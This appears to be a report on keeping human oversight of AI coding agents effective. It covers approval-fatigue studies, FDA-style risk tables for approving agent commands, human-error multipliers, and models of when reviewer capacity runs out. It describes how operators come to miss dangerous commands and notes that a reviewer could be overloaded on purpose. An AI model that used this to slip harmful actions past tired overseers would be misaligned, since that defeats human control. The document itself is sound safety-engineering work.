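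This is the most direct evidence so far that approval prompts fail the way the engineer's did, but it has weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval, and it doesn't report how it chose when each dangerous command would appear. If people who clicked faster got through more prompts, they made up a larger share of those who reached the fiftieth, and some of the drop from 17% to 5% reflects that change rather than the effect of seeing 50 prompts.

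Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Ordinary users refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones to some extent early in a session, but after 50 prompts they refused dangerous commands hardly more often than safe ones.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory study of mistakes in finished code. In the study, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a defect. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they left 43 of 71 such defects unfixed (61%). In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. An operator's confidence is therefore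 a poor guide to whether they have missed something.

In two of the other tasks, the checks failed visibly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are very small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but the results suggest that a visible failure makes people alert for only a short time.

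Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. In between, they saw how their first three solutions had performed. Practice may explain part of the gain, but feedback also helped Mackworth's volunteers in the 1940s. More skilled Python programmers found more defects, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment on user-written rules. People who decided whether to approve each action themselves were prompted about 238 actions that went beyond what the agent should have done, and they allowed 96 of them (40.3%).

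| Study | What people had to catch | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command among ordinary prompts | 86% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden defect in two of six tasks | 61% |
| Experiment on user-written rules | Several overreaching actions in a simulated day's work | 40% |

People missed the largest share of harmful actions in the studies where those actions were rarest, as in the older vigilance experiments. The studies also differ in task, participants and stakes, so rarity may not be the reason. A developer should not use any of these percentages in a risk analysis as the miss rate for a different product. But the percentages do rule out the assumption that an operator who sees a harmful action will nearly always stop it.

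None of the studies of agent supervision measured how errors change with sleep or hours worked. The closest figures come from other sources, which report working time but don't link it to errors. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. In its experiment, Anthropic counted prompts rather than hours and grouped together everyone who had seen 50 or more. The results therefore can't show whether operators do even worse by their 200th prompt, or how much of the decline a night's sleep would reverse.

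## Writing the use-related risk analysis

A developer can work out in advance where operators are likely to make errors and how much harm would follow, even though it can't copy a miss rate from someone else's experiment. Makers of medical products do this in a use-related risk analysis (URRA), a table that lists every user task, the errors users could make, the harm each error could cause, the controls against it and how the maker will test those controls.

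FDA's *Purpose and Content of Use-Related Risk Analyses* (2024) sets out the steps of the analysis for drugs that come with a delivery device. It was still a draft in May 2026, according to FDA's list of *Combination Products Guidance Documents*. It doesn't bind drug companies or developers of coding agents, but the developers can use its method with little change.

### The seven steps

1. List every task. FDA separates user tasks, which people perform physically, from knowledge tasks, which depend on understanding the label. An observer can see whether an operator clicks "deny", but has to ask her whether she knows which files the backup covers.
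2. List the errors people could reasonably make in each task. The simplest is leaving the task out. FDA also asks for foreseeable misuse, including use by people the maker did not have in mind, such as a colleague who answers prompts under someone else's login.
3. State the harm from each error, both when it happens once and when the same person keeps making it. An operator who lets an agent rent a server that nobody needs wastes a few dollars. If she does it every working day for a year, the bill could be large.
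4. Mark the critical tasks, meaning those that could cause harm if the user does them wrongly or not at all. For drug products, FDA counts any harm, including compromised medical care. For devices, the harm has to be serious.
5. Name the controls for each error. Design comes before instructions and training, as in the medical-device standards. In one of FDA's examples, a company realises early on that patients could damage their livers by departing from a schedule that rises from one tablet a day to four, so it designs packaging that guides them through it.
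6. Name the test for each control. This is usually a task in a simulated session with representative users. An engineer can test some controls without them, such as the force it takes to pull off a cap.
7. Update the table when the design changes or new risks emerge, including after release.

The rest of the analysis depends on how finely the developer divides the tasks in the first step. FDA's 2016 guidance on medical devices divides a home blood-glucose test into seven tasks, the last four of which are waiting for the result, reading it, interpreting it and deciding what to do. A developer who listed only physical actions would have one task for an approval prompt, pressing "allow" or "deny", and nowhere to record that the operator misread the path.

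The 2024 draft ends with two sample rows for an imaginary autoinjector, a pen-shaped device for injecting a drug. In shortened form they are:

| Task | Use error | Harm | Critical? | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull off the cap | The user does not pull it off at first | A delay with no significant clinical effect | No | A ridged cap that comes off with a light pull; a diagram in the instructions | Simulated use |
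| Press the green button against the skin and hold for 10 seconds | The user holds it for less than 10 seconds | An incomplete dose, which may worsen symptoms even after one error | Yes | An instruction to hold the button until it clicks | Simulated use |

The button matters a good deal but has only an instruction as its control, while the cap, which hardly matters, has a design control. FDA generally expects makers to rely on design where they can. The rows illustrate a format, and FDA may not have meant them as a model of good controls, so a developer can use the format but shouldn't copy the control in the second row.

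The button also shows that whether a task counts as critical depends on the threshold for serious harm. FDA's draft *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022) limits serious harm to death and to injuries that threaten life, do permanent damage or need treatment to prevent permanent damage. Worse symptoms after one weak dose would often not qualify. A developer of coding agents has to write a new threshold anyway, because deleting a customer's records injures nobody. The method can still cover such cases, since the ISO definition of harm includes damage to property.

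### What FDA added in 2026

In May 2026 FDA issued final guidance on the human-factors evidence that device makers should include when they apply to sell a device. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), two members of FDA's human factors team, explained it in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, presented at an online meeting in July. The guidance recommends a table much like the autoinjector one, with separate columns for the hazardous situation and the severity of harm.

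A flowchart sorts applications into three categories. In category 1 the maker sends a short summary, and in category 2 it gives reasons for leaving out test results. In category 3 it sends a full report that includes the risk analysis and the results of a validation test, in which representative users try the finished design.

The 2022 draft put every new device with a critical task in category 3. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the final version adds a further question, Decision Point D. The maker now also considers how similar interfaces have performed in use, how complex this one is and whether the existing controls are adequate. FDA does not expect test results for a spring-loaded lancet for drawing a drop of blood, even though it has critical tasks, because the device is simple and similar lancets have been on sale for years.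 FDA does expect test results when the maker of an implanted infusion pump replaces the doctor's monochrome programming screen with a colour touchscreen, because the interface is complex and has a history of use errors. humanfactors.ca's *Decision Point D and Other Changes* lists other circumstances that favour testing, such as novel technology, a new use environment and recent reports of harm from use errors.

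By these criteria, a coding agent would need test results. Its users' professional experience may not be a good reason to skip testing, because practice with approval prompts can make people worse at catching dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught a smaller share of these commands after many prompts than early in a session. FDA's 2024 draft does accept a similar argument from experience, but for nurses using a prefilled syringe much like those they handle all the time.

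In another of FDA's examples, a company changes the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut but leaves the interface alone, so it needs to submit only the short summary. This example is a poor guide for AI developers because, even with the same interface, a new model can change which commands an agent proposes, how it explains them and how often it is wrong. Each of these changes could affect what the operator misses. Fiala and Maiorana stressed that the category determines only what a maker submits, not what human-factors work it should do. An agent's developer should therefore revisit the risk analysis after a model update even if every screen is identical.

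That doesn't require a new round of human testing every month. Where a change affects critical tasks but the existing controls still work, FDA lets the maker give reasons instead of new test results. The reasons should include objective evidence that the controls remain effective (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*). With each new model, a developer can automatically check that a block on deleting customer records still works, but has to test a clearer prompt with people to find out whether it does.

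FDA also revised its 2016 guidance in August 2026. Research Collective, a consultancy, found the process largely unchanged, but the definition of abnormal use now closely follows the IEC wording. It is therefore less useful for a manufacturer to argue that a shortcut is "reckless".

### A worked table for approving an agent's commands

Suppose the engineer's four agents run commands under her account, which can reach customer records and the live payment system. The software saves a copy of each file in the project folder before an agent changes it, and keeps the copy for an hour. It does not back up anything outside that folder. Prompts appear in front of whatever she is doing, and pressing Enter approves them.

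The developer sets three levels of severity. Minor harm takes the operator a few minutes to fix. Moderate harm loses the team money or several days' work. Serious harm destroys something nobody can restore, exposes secret information or disrupts a service that customers use. A task is critical if an error in it could cause serious harm.

The second column, the operator's condition, is an addition to FDA's format. FDA expects makers to consider the user's circumstances, which in its example of an emergency autoinjector include noise, distraction and the stress of the emergency. But FDA's table has no column for these circumstances, so an author can easily fill in every row with a calm and rested user in mind.

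| Task | Operator's condition | Possible use error | Harm and severity | Critical? | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the prompt | Fresh, one agent | Overlooks it for ten minutes | The agent waits. Minor | No | A sound and a count of waiting prompts | Measure how long prompts wait |
| Notice the prompt | Many agents at once | Presses Enter for one agent just as another's prompt appears, and approves it unseen | The agent permanently deletes files outside the project. Serious | Yes | New prompts cannot take over the keyboard | Make a prompt appear while the participant is answering another |
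| Understand the command | Fresh | Misses a deletion in the second half of a long line | The agent permanently deletes files. Serious | Yes | The prompt shows each effect on its own line | Ask participants what the command would do |
| Judge whether it fits the request | Fresh | Approves renting a server the job does not need | Once, a few dollars; every day for a year, a large bill. Moderate | No | A spending limit | Check the limit automatically |
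| Judge whether it fits the request | Interrupted | Forgets what she asked for and approves a change to the live payment system | Customers cannot pay. Serious | Yes | The agent has its own account, with no access to the live system | Attempt the change from the agent's account |
| Judge whether it can be undone | Late in shift | Takes the records folder for another temporary one | The agent deletes the only copy of a customer's records. Serious | Yes | Deleted folders stay recoverable for 30 days | Plant a similar request late in a long session; restore a deleted folder |
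| Choose "allow once", "always allow" or "deny" | Late in shift | Chooses "always allow" to stop the prompts | A later deletion runs without a prompt. Serious | Yes | "Always allow" never covers deletions and ends with the session | Grant the permission, then attempt a deletion |
| Choose "allow once", "always allow" or "deny" | Any | Decides to deny, but presses Enter out of habit | The agent permanently deletes files. Serious | Yes | Enter cannot approve a deletion | Plant deletions among harmless prompts and ask participants what they meant to do |
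| Stop a running agent | Fresh, watching it | Stops it five minutes after it starts overwriting customer data in the project folder | She restores the saved copies. Minor | No | A stop button on every screen | Time how long participants take |
| Stop a running agent | Late in shift | Goes home without noticing what it is doing | The saved copies expire and nobody can restore the data. Serious | Yes | The software keeps saved copies until someone has reviewed the work | Start a fault near the end of a long session and see who leaves it running |
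| Know what the saved copies cover (knowledge task) | Any | Believes they cover every file the agent can reach | She approves a deletion that nobody can reverse. Serious | Yes | The prompt marks files that have no saved copy | Ask participants which files they could get back |

The operator's condition changes the rating of three tasks. If a fresh operator with one agent overlooks a prompt, the agent only waits. With four agents, she may be pressing Enter for one when another's prompt appears, and so approve a command she has never seen. When judging whether a command fits her request, a fresh operator may approve a server the job does not need, but after an interruption she may forget what she asked for and approve a change to the live payment system. A fresh operator who stops an agent five minutes late can restore the data, but if she is tired and leaves the agent running overnight, the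 saved copies expire and she can no longer restore it.

In each case the condition makes the harm worse, because it leads to a different error or makes the error last longer. If fatigue only made an operator misread commands more often, each misreading would be no more severe, so the row's rating would stay the same. A task needs a separate row only for those of the four conditions that change the error, the harm or the control. The task is critical if any of its rows is.

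FDA's definition of a critical task covers a task the user does not perform at all, so a thorough analyst might have marked "stop a running agent" as critical without the extra column. But she would have had to imagine an agent running all night with nobody watching, which the column prompts her to do.

The ratings depend on the product as well as the operator. If the software kept saved copies for a month, leaving the agent to run overnight would be only a nuisance, and the developer could change the rating once tests had shown that the copies worked.

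### Why severity decides what is critical

All six approval tasks are critical in at least one row, although some of the errors may be very rare. The analysis doesn't rate likelihood, though many safety engineers would have done so. Device makers traditionally multiplied likelihood and severity ratings to get a "risk priority number", but MedTech Intelligence, a trade publication, describes this method as outdated for use errors because their likelihood is so hard to estimate.

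Suppose severity and likelihood are each rated from 1 to 5 and multiplied to give a score. Deleting the customer's records gets 5 for severity, and a developer who trusts the engineer gives it 1 for likelihood. Overlooking a prompt for ten minutes gets 1 for severity and 5 for likelihood. Both errors score 5, so they appear equally important. A colleague who has read the experiments on agent supervision might guess 4 for the deletion's likelihood, which would raise its score to 20 with no change to the product's design.

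FDA's 2016 guidance states that the probability of a use error is very difficult to determine, and that many use errors can't be anticipated until someone simulates and observes the use of the device. Severity is easier to establish. The developer can find out whether the records have a backup, but not how often a tired engineer will mistake the records folder for a temporary one.

Leaving out probability has drawbacks. ISO 14971 defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society, pointed out in comments on the 2022 draft that FDA's table had no column for probability. Severity alone also doesn't give the developer a ranking. A developer with eight critical rows and time to fix three needs some idea of frequency to choose among them, and needs it again to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The label "critical" is only for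 deciding which tasks must have a control and a test, and a low guess at frequency shouldn't excuse a task from either.

A long list of critical tasks can also be a sign that the agent has too much access. If its account can't open the customer records, the agent can't delete them even when an operator approves it, and the developer can remove that harm from the table. A clearer prompt may prevent some wrong approvals, but the rest do as much damage as before, so the task stays critical.

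### Finding errors that nobody thought of

Someone writing the table at a desk will think of an operator misreading a command, but probably not of nurses taping patients' barcodes to door frames, which researchers discovered by watching them. FDA recommends this kind of observation, which it calls contextual inquiry, where the developer watches people use a similar product in their normal workplace and asks why they did what they did. For a coding agent, it would be worth sitting beside an engineer from four in the afternoon until she goes home. The observer might find that she answers prompts on her phone during meetings, or has written a script that presses Enter for her.

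Interviews can cover what an observer misses. FDA notes that people may discuss some things more easily alone than in a group, and an engineer is unlikely to describe her Enter script in front of her manager.

Complaints, incident logs, and the staff who train or sell to customers are other sources. FDA also advises makers to look at similar products from other companies. For agents, the public accident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected are a good start. The developer's own logs may contain near misses that nobody reported. If an operator approves a command and then stops the agent or restores a file within a minute, she probably regretted the approval. Approvals that come faster than anyone could read the text are also worth examining.

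In a failure modes and effects analysis, a team goes through the tasks one at a time and asks how each could fail and what would happen next. FDA suggests that the team include someone who uses the product, a design engineer and a human factors specialist. When denying a request, an operator could act too late, deny the wrong agent's request, or deny the right one without giving a reason, so that the agent tries to reach the same result by another command. An engineer who uses agents every day will probably think of the third failure before a designer does.

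A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards. The customer's records disappear for good only if the agent's account can delete them, no other copy exists, and the deletion command runs. The command runs either because the operator approves it or because no prompt appears. No prompt appears if she has chosen "always allow", turned on a mode that skips permissions, or approved a script that contains the deletion. The team can then see that a second copy of the records would prevent the loss whatever the operator does, which a team that began with the operator's tasks could easily overlook.

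Both methods depend on what the team can imagine. FDA warns that use errors are often "surprising" to analysts and that the team also needs to watch people in simulated use. Even then, participants may be unrealistically careful or well trained, so a session without errors does not prove that the list is complete.

### Faults a reviewer can look for

A reviewer can start by crossing out every entry in the control column that only gives people information or assumes they will pay attention, such as "user will read carefully", "operator has had training" or "warning in the manual". Any critical row with nothing left lacks an adequate control. FDA's autoinjector button would fail this check. The 2016 guidance notes that labels may not be at hand when the user needs them, and training relies on memory. "User will read carefully" is worse than a weak control because it only restates the task,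 when the row is there because the user might not read carefully.

The error column should include shortcuts that operators take on purpose. If it lists only misreading, forgetting and pressing the wrong key, the author has probably left these out. The reviewer can check for operators choosing "always allow", approving requests unread, sharing logins and using any mode that turns off the prompts. If the author excluded these as abnormal use, the file should explain why no reasonable change to the interface would have helped.

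Many analyses also assume one ideal operator, usually "a trained software engineer" with nothing else to do. The reviewer can check for this by asking whether a few rows of the table would change if the operator were supervising four agents at half past six in the evening. If they would and the table doesn't reflect it, the author has considered only the best case.

A reviewer can easily spot an out-of-date table by comparing the date of its last change with the product's release history and looking for a row that covers each of the three most recent incidents. If the agent gained the ability to send email in the spring and no row covers email, nobody has updated the analysis. Fiala and Maiorana describe the URRA as a "living document" that should cover non-critical tasks as well as critical ones. If the table contains only critical tasks, a reviewer can't check the decisions to leave others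 out.

As a last check, the reviewer should follow a critical row to its test. According to humanfactors.ca, the final guidance emphasises that readers should be able to trace each task through the rest of the documentation. The reviewer should then confirm that the test reproduces the condition in the row. If the row concerns an operator late in her shift and the participants were rested volunteers at ten in the morning, a good result is weak evidence that a tired operator would avoid the error.

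### When nobody can list everything an agent might do

Approving a command can do almost anything the computer can, unlike pressing the button on an autoinjector, which does one thing. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take. A risk analysis therefore can't truthfully claim to cover them all.

This is less damaging to the method than it may seem, because the rows list what the operator does. She has to notice, understand, judge and choose whatever the agent proposes. Only the harm column is open-ended, and there the developer can list classes of consequence instead of commands. For the engineer's agents, five classes would cover most of the serious possibilities:

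- destroying something that nobody can restore
- sending information outside the company
- changing a system that customers are using
- spending money or making a commitment
- widening the agent's own permissions or turning off a safeguard

An agent can delete a file in many ways, but they all cause the same loss, and one control, such as a backup the agent can't reach, can protect against all of them.

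It can be difficult to tell which class a command belongs to. "python3 setup.py" could belong to any of the five, depending on the script's contents. The developer can avoid much of this difficulty by starting from what the agent can access. An administrator can list its accounts, folders, payment methods and network connections. If the agent's account can delete the customer records, the developer assumes that some command will eventually delete them and analyses that loss, without having to predict which command. When nobody can tell what a script will do, the developer should assume it will do the most harmful thing its access allows.

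Harmless steps that combine into a harmful result are harder to deal with. One agent copies customer records into a folder to test the payment module, and an hour later another agent publishes that folder on a website. Each request makes sense on its own, and even a rested operator who reads both prompts could approve them. A fault tree that starts from "customer records became public" might reveal this route, but only if someone asks how the records could have got into the folder. The developer can't rely on approval prompts to prevent this kind of harm and needs a control at the point where it would occur, such as a check on everything that leaves the company.

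The developer should also update the analysis whenever the list of what the agent can reach grows. Before switching on a new tool, account or connection, the developer should go through the operator's tasks again.

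## Estimating how misses rise with workload

A developer needs to estimate how often operators will make errors to choose which critical tasks to fix first, or how many approval prompts to send one person. Nobody can predict this reliably, but rough estimates still help in comparing designs. The developer can multiply a standard error rate by a factor for each adverse condition, or model an operator whose reliability falls as the prompts add up.

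### Multiplying a standard error rate

Jerry Williams introduced the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1985, and analysts have since used it in nuclear power, rail, aviation and healthcare. The analyst first picks whichever of nine task descriptions fits best, each with its own base error probability. A second list has 38 adverse conditions, each with a maximum multiplier. For every condition that applies, the analyst judges what proportion of its full effect is present, from 0 to 1. Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues (2021), in *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART*, print both lists and the formula:

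error probability = base probability × [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1], with one bracket for each condition

If the proportion is 0, the bracket equals 1 and the condition changes nothing. If the proportion is 1, the full multiplier applies.

Suppose an analyst applies this to the engineer at half past six, when she has to decide whether to allow a deletion. Her task probably fits best in the category of routine, rapid and highly practised tasks that need little skill, which has a base probability of 0.02. Aghaei and colleagues suggest the same category for an electrician checking that a power line is dead. The engineer is short of time, and the analyst judges that 40% of the full effect of time pressure applies. She also slept badly, and the analyst applies the full effect of poor sleep.

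| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Proportion | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time to detect and correct errors | 11 | 0.4 | (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 | 5 |
| Disrupted sleep | 1.1 | 1 | (1.1 − 1) × 1 + 1 | 1.1 |

The operator's estimated miss rate is 0.02 × 5 × 1.1 = 0.11, or about one harmful request in nine. Giving her enough time would remove the factor of 5 and cut the rate to 2.2%, while a good night's sleep would remove the factor of 1.1 and cut it only to 10%.

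Bell and Williams (2016) revised some of these values in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*. They raised the sleep multiplier to 1.2 for every 24 hours of lost sleep, so someone who has missed two nights gets 1.44. They also added a multiplier of up to 4 for interruptions, and one of 2.4 for the difference between the best time of day, around four in the afternoon, and the worst, around three in the morning. The engineer gets no penalty for the time of day, because people are still a little better than average at half past six. Even after the revision, lost sleep raises the estimate far less than lack of time does.

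The result depends heavily on the analyst's choices. The list of tasks also includes a fairly simple one done rapidly or with scant attention, which fits the engineer's two-hundredth prompt well. Its base probability is 0.09, and choosing it would raise the estimate from 11% to 50%. The list of conditions also includes an override that is too easy to reach, with a multiplier of 9, and an Enter key that approves anything surely qualifies. Adding half of that condition's effect to the original estimate would raise it to 55%. But the engineer presses Enter quickly partly because she is short of time, so the analyst may be counting one problem twice. With enough overlapping conditions, the product can exceed 1, in which case analysts treat failure as certain, according to HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry.

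HEART also gives little weight to the condition most like approval fatigue. For highly repetitive work with a low mental load, it multiplies the error rate by 1.1 for the first half hour and by 1.05 after that. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only 5% after 50 prompts. A multiplier on the error rate doesn't show this drop clearly because testers already missed most of the commands early on, so misses rose by a factor of only 1.14, from 83% to 95%.

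### How far to trust the multipliers

American nuclear regulators use a similar method called SPAR-H. Its base error rates are 0.01 for working out what is going on and 0.001 for carrying out an action, and eight factors raise or lower them. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) lists a multiplier of 10 for barely adequate time and 5 for "degraded fitness", which could cover the engineer's tiredness. Under both conditions, the estimated chance of misjudging a deletion request is 0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.5. HEART gave 0.11 for the same engineer, or 0.24 with the time shortage counted in full.

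Most of the gap comes from tiredness, which multiplies errors by 5 in one method and 1.1 in the other. Boring and Blackman explain that the developers of SPAR-H found little evidence about fitness for duty. They used a cautious multiplier of 25 in 1995 and later added a level with a multiplier of 5, after consulting HEART. The time multiplier has a firmer origin in a 1983 nuclear handbook, which compares control-room staff who have 20 minutes to diagnose an abnormal event with staff who have 30. That job is very different from an operator's, where the comparison is between giving a prompt two seconds and giving it twenty.

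Both methods also assume that the effects of separate conditions multiply, although according to the SPAR-H documentation they may not. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since compiled a larger set of error data, including results on several conditions acting at once.

HEART's multipliers have been checked more, though less than the method's long use might suggest. Bell and Williams went through about 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable error data. They left 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, some because new evidence supported them and others only because nothing new contradicted them. For example, they kept the multiplier of 2.5 for a conflict between immediate and long-term objectives, although nobody has systematically studied that conflict. The engineer faces it when she wants the disk space now and the records kept for years. Williams also invented the method he was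 reviewing. The paper acknowledges that the size of the effects is more uncertain than their existence or ranking.

In the best-known independent test, from 1997, Barry Kirwan and colleagues compared estimates from HEART and two other methods with known error rates. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) reports that all three were reasonably accurate and none was clearly best. *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk* gives the average precision as 72%, with a range of 60% to 87%. Tests of this kind usually count an estimate as precise if it falls within a factor of ten of the true value, so 72% is less impressive than it sounds. By that standard, an estimated miss rate of 11% would be precise for an operator who misses one harmful request in fifty, and also for one who misses nearly all of them.

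A developer therefore shouldn't put 11% in a safety case. That figure is probably too low anyway, given how much people missed in the experiments on agent supervision. The method is more useful for deciding what to fix first. Lack of time has a larger multiplier than tiredness in both HEART and SPAR-H, which is a reason to reduce the number of prompts the engineer gets before rearranging her shifts. Her hours still matter if they are extreme, as they were for the hospital interns on very long shifts.

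### An operator with a limited capacity

Neither method counts prompts. An analyst can raise the proportion for time shortage on a busy day, but nothing in the formula distinguishes the engineer's tenth prompt from her two-hundredth. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple formula that does:

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here r is the chance that the operator catches a harmful action, n is the number of prompts she has seen, and C is her capacity. She catches every harmful action up to prompt C. After that, r falls by two percentage points with each prompt until it reaches 20%, where it stays. With a capacity of 50, she catches 80% of harmful actions at prompt 60, 50% at prompt 75, and 20% from prompt 90 onwards.

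Suppose the engineer's agents take 500 actions in a day, 10 of them harmful. Software scores each action for risk and sends her the riskiest, and the rest run without a prompt. Suppose also that the harmful actions she sees are spread evenly among her prompts. If the software sends her all 500, the first 50 contain one harmful action, which she catches. The next 40 contain 0.8 on average, of which she misses about 0.3. The last 410 contain 8.2, of which she misses 80%, or about 6.6. She therefore misses about 6.9 of the 10.

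| Prompts sent | Harmful actions among them | Harmful actions never sent | Missed by the operator | Total let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 9 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 60 | 8 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 |

The best of these four settings is 60 prompts, although two harmful actions then run without a prompt. With 30 prompts, the engineer catches every harmful action she is shown, but she is shown too few of them. Raising the number from 60 to 100 shows her one more harmful action, but she misses about two more of those she is shown.

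The middle setting works best because the software ranks actions fairly well. One in five of the 30 actions it ranks riskiest is harmful, compared with one in 15 of the next 30, one in 40 of the next 40, and one in 400 of the last 400. Each additional prompt is less likely to matter but takes as much attention. If the software chose actions at random, sending all 500 would be best, because even an exhausted operator in this model catches a fifth of the harmful actions she sees. A developer therefore has to show that the software can tell risky actions from safe ones before cutting prompts.

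The best number of prompts to send also depends on the operator's capacity. With a capacity of 10 instead of 50, sending 30 prompts lets 4.8 harmful actions through and sending 60 lets 5.3 through, so 30 becomes the better choice. Adding people can help more than changing the number of prompts. If two engineers with a capacity of 50 each split the 100 prompts evenly, they catch all nine harmful actions in them, and only the one that the software never sent gets through.

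### What the simulation found

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge, such as installing an unfamiliar package or running a disguised deletion. A language model and fixed rules scored each action for risk. The simulation varied the escalation rate, which is the share of actions sent to a person for a decision.

| Operator's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through when everything is sent |
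|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Without fatigue in the model, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost every action to the reviewer. This was because the scoring was too weak to identify actions that could safely run without review, and a missed catastrophe carried 50 times the penalty of a needless prompt. When the model included fatigue, sending every action was worse than sending about two thirds of them.

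These test results do not justify prompting a real operator about two thirds of an agent's actions. A high escalation rate is bound to look good when most actions are dangerous, and 83 of the 125 test actions were dangerous by the paper's definition. In the engineer's invented day, only 10 of 500 actions were dangerous.

No people took part in the study. Turan assumed the shape of the curve and says this is why the best rate falls below 100%. The labels are also one person's judgement. Three simulated reviewers, played by a language model with different attitudes to risk, agreed only moderately about which actions were safe (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The most relaxed called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the most cautious called 45 safe. One team may record an approval as a miss when another would consider it correct, so a developer has to settle what counts as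 harmful before estimating how misses rise with workload. Turan also warns that someone could overload a reviewer on purpose, which makes an operator's capacity a security concern as well as a staffing one.

### Earlier work on tiring reviewers

In research on "learning to defer", software learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Most of that research treated the person as equally accurate all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption in a system called FALCON, which measures the person's workload by counting the cases it passes to them. It assumes that as the count grows, the person's accuracy rises briefly while they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. The system learns by trial and error which cases to pass on, based on both the case and the count, while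 keeping the person's share of the work within set limits.

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four image collections, including colon tissue slides, using simulated people with different fatigue curves. It was more accurate than four earlier systems on all four collections, by about one to three percentage points on average across different divisions of the work between person and software. Its advantage over the best rival was 0.8 points when the simulated person's performance stayed high and 5 points when the person's accuracy dropped from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases. When the person hardly tired, dividing the work had no clear benefit over giving it all to either the person or the software.

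The paper's only comparison with real people uses a study of radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correct recalls for further tests fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings, without any warm-up. FALCON still did best when the simulated person followed that curve. This checks the shape of the curve, but the decisions were still simulated, and the model treats easy and hard cases as equally tiring.

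The radiologists' decline is much gentler than the one in Turan's formula, where an operator with a capacity of 50 goes from perfect to 20% within 90 prompts. This difference matters a lot for the engineer's day, so the table below repeats the calculation with other curves. It shows two possibilities for the radiologists, because nobody measured what happens after the 100th reading. It assumes that Anthropic's testers catch 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% afterwards.

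| Prompts sent | Assumed curve, capacity 50 | Radiologists, levelling off at 66% | Radiologists, decline continuing | Anthropic's testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 9.0 |
| 60 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| 30 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 9.0 |

*Harmful actions let through, out of 10*

If the engineer tires like the radiologists and then levels off, sending her everything is the best of the four settings. If her decline continues at the same rate, 100 prompts are better. So "fewer prompts are safer" is not a law, and how she performs late in a long day could decide the question. (She would also need the time to read 500 prompts, which none of these curves takes into account.)

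If she performs like Anthropic's testers, she will miss about nine out of ten harmful actions however many prompts she gets, and the developer will need a control that doesn't depend on her.

### When harmful actions are rare

These models leave out how rare the harmful actions are. People miss a larger share of targets when few are present, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images of baggage found about 93% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 70% when 1% did, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. Misses therefore rose about fourfold. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers also show the effect.

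The older vigilance experiments also found that people miss rare targets, but those targets appeared only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in the newer search experiments, the image stays on the screen until the person moves on. Most approval prompts also wait for an answer, so the search experiments are the closer comparison, and an operator can miss a rare harmful action even when she has as much time as she wants.

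The best evidence from real work is *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), a study of breast cancer screening. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary workload, where cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed in the clinic were found by all six.

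Besides the difference in rarity, the radiologists knew that the laboratory cases were a test. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful in the laboratory, if anything. The radiologists also read those 100 cases in about three hours and still missed fewer. Healthy cases led to false alarms 20% of the time in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be chance. One would expect more misses and fewer false alarms from people who have become more reluctant to report a target.

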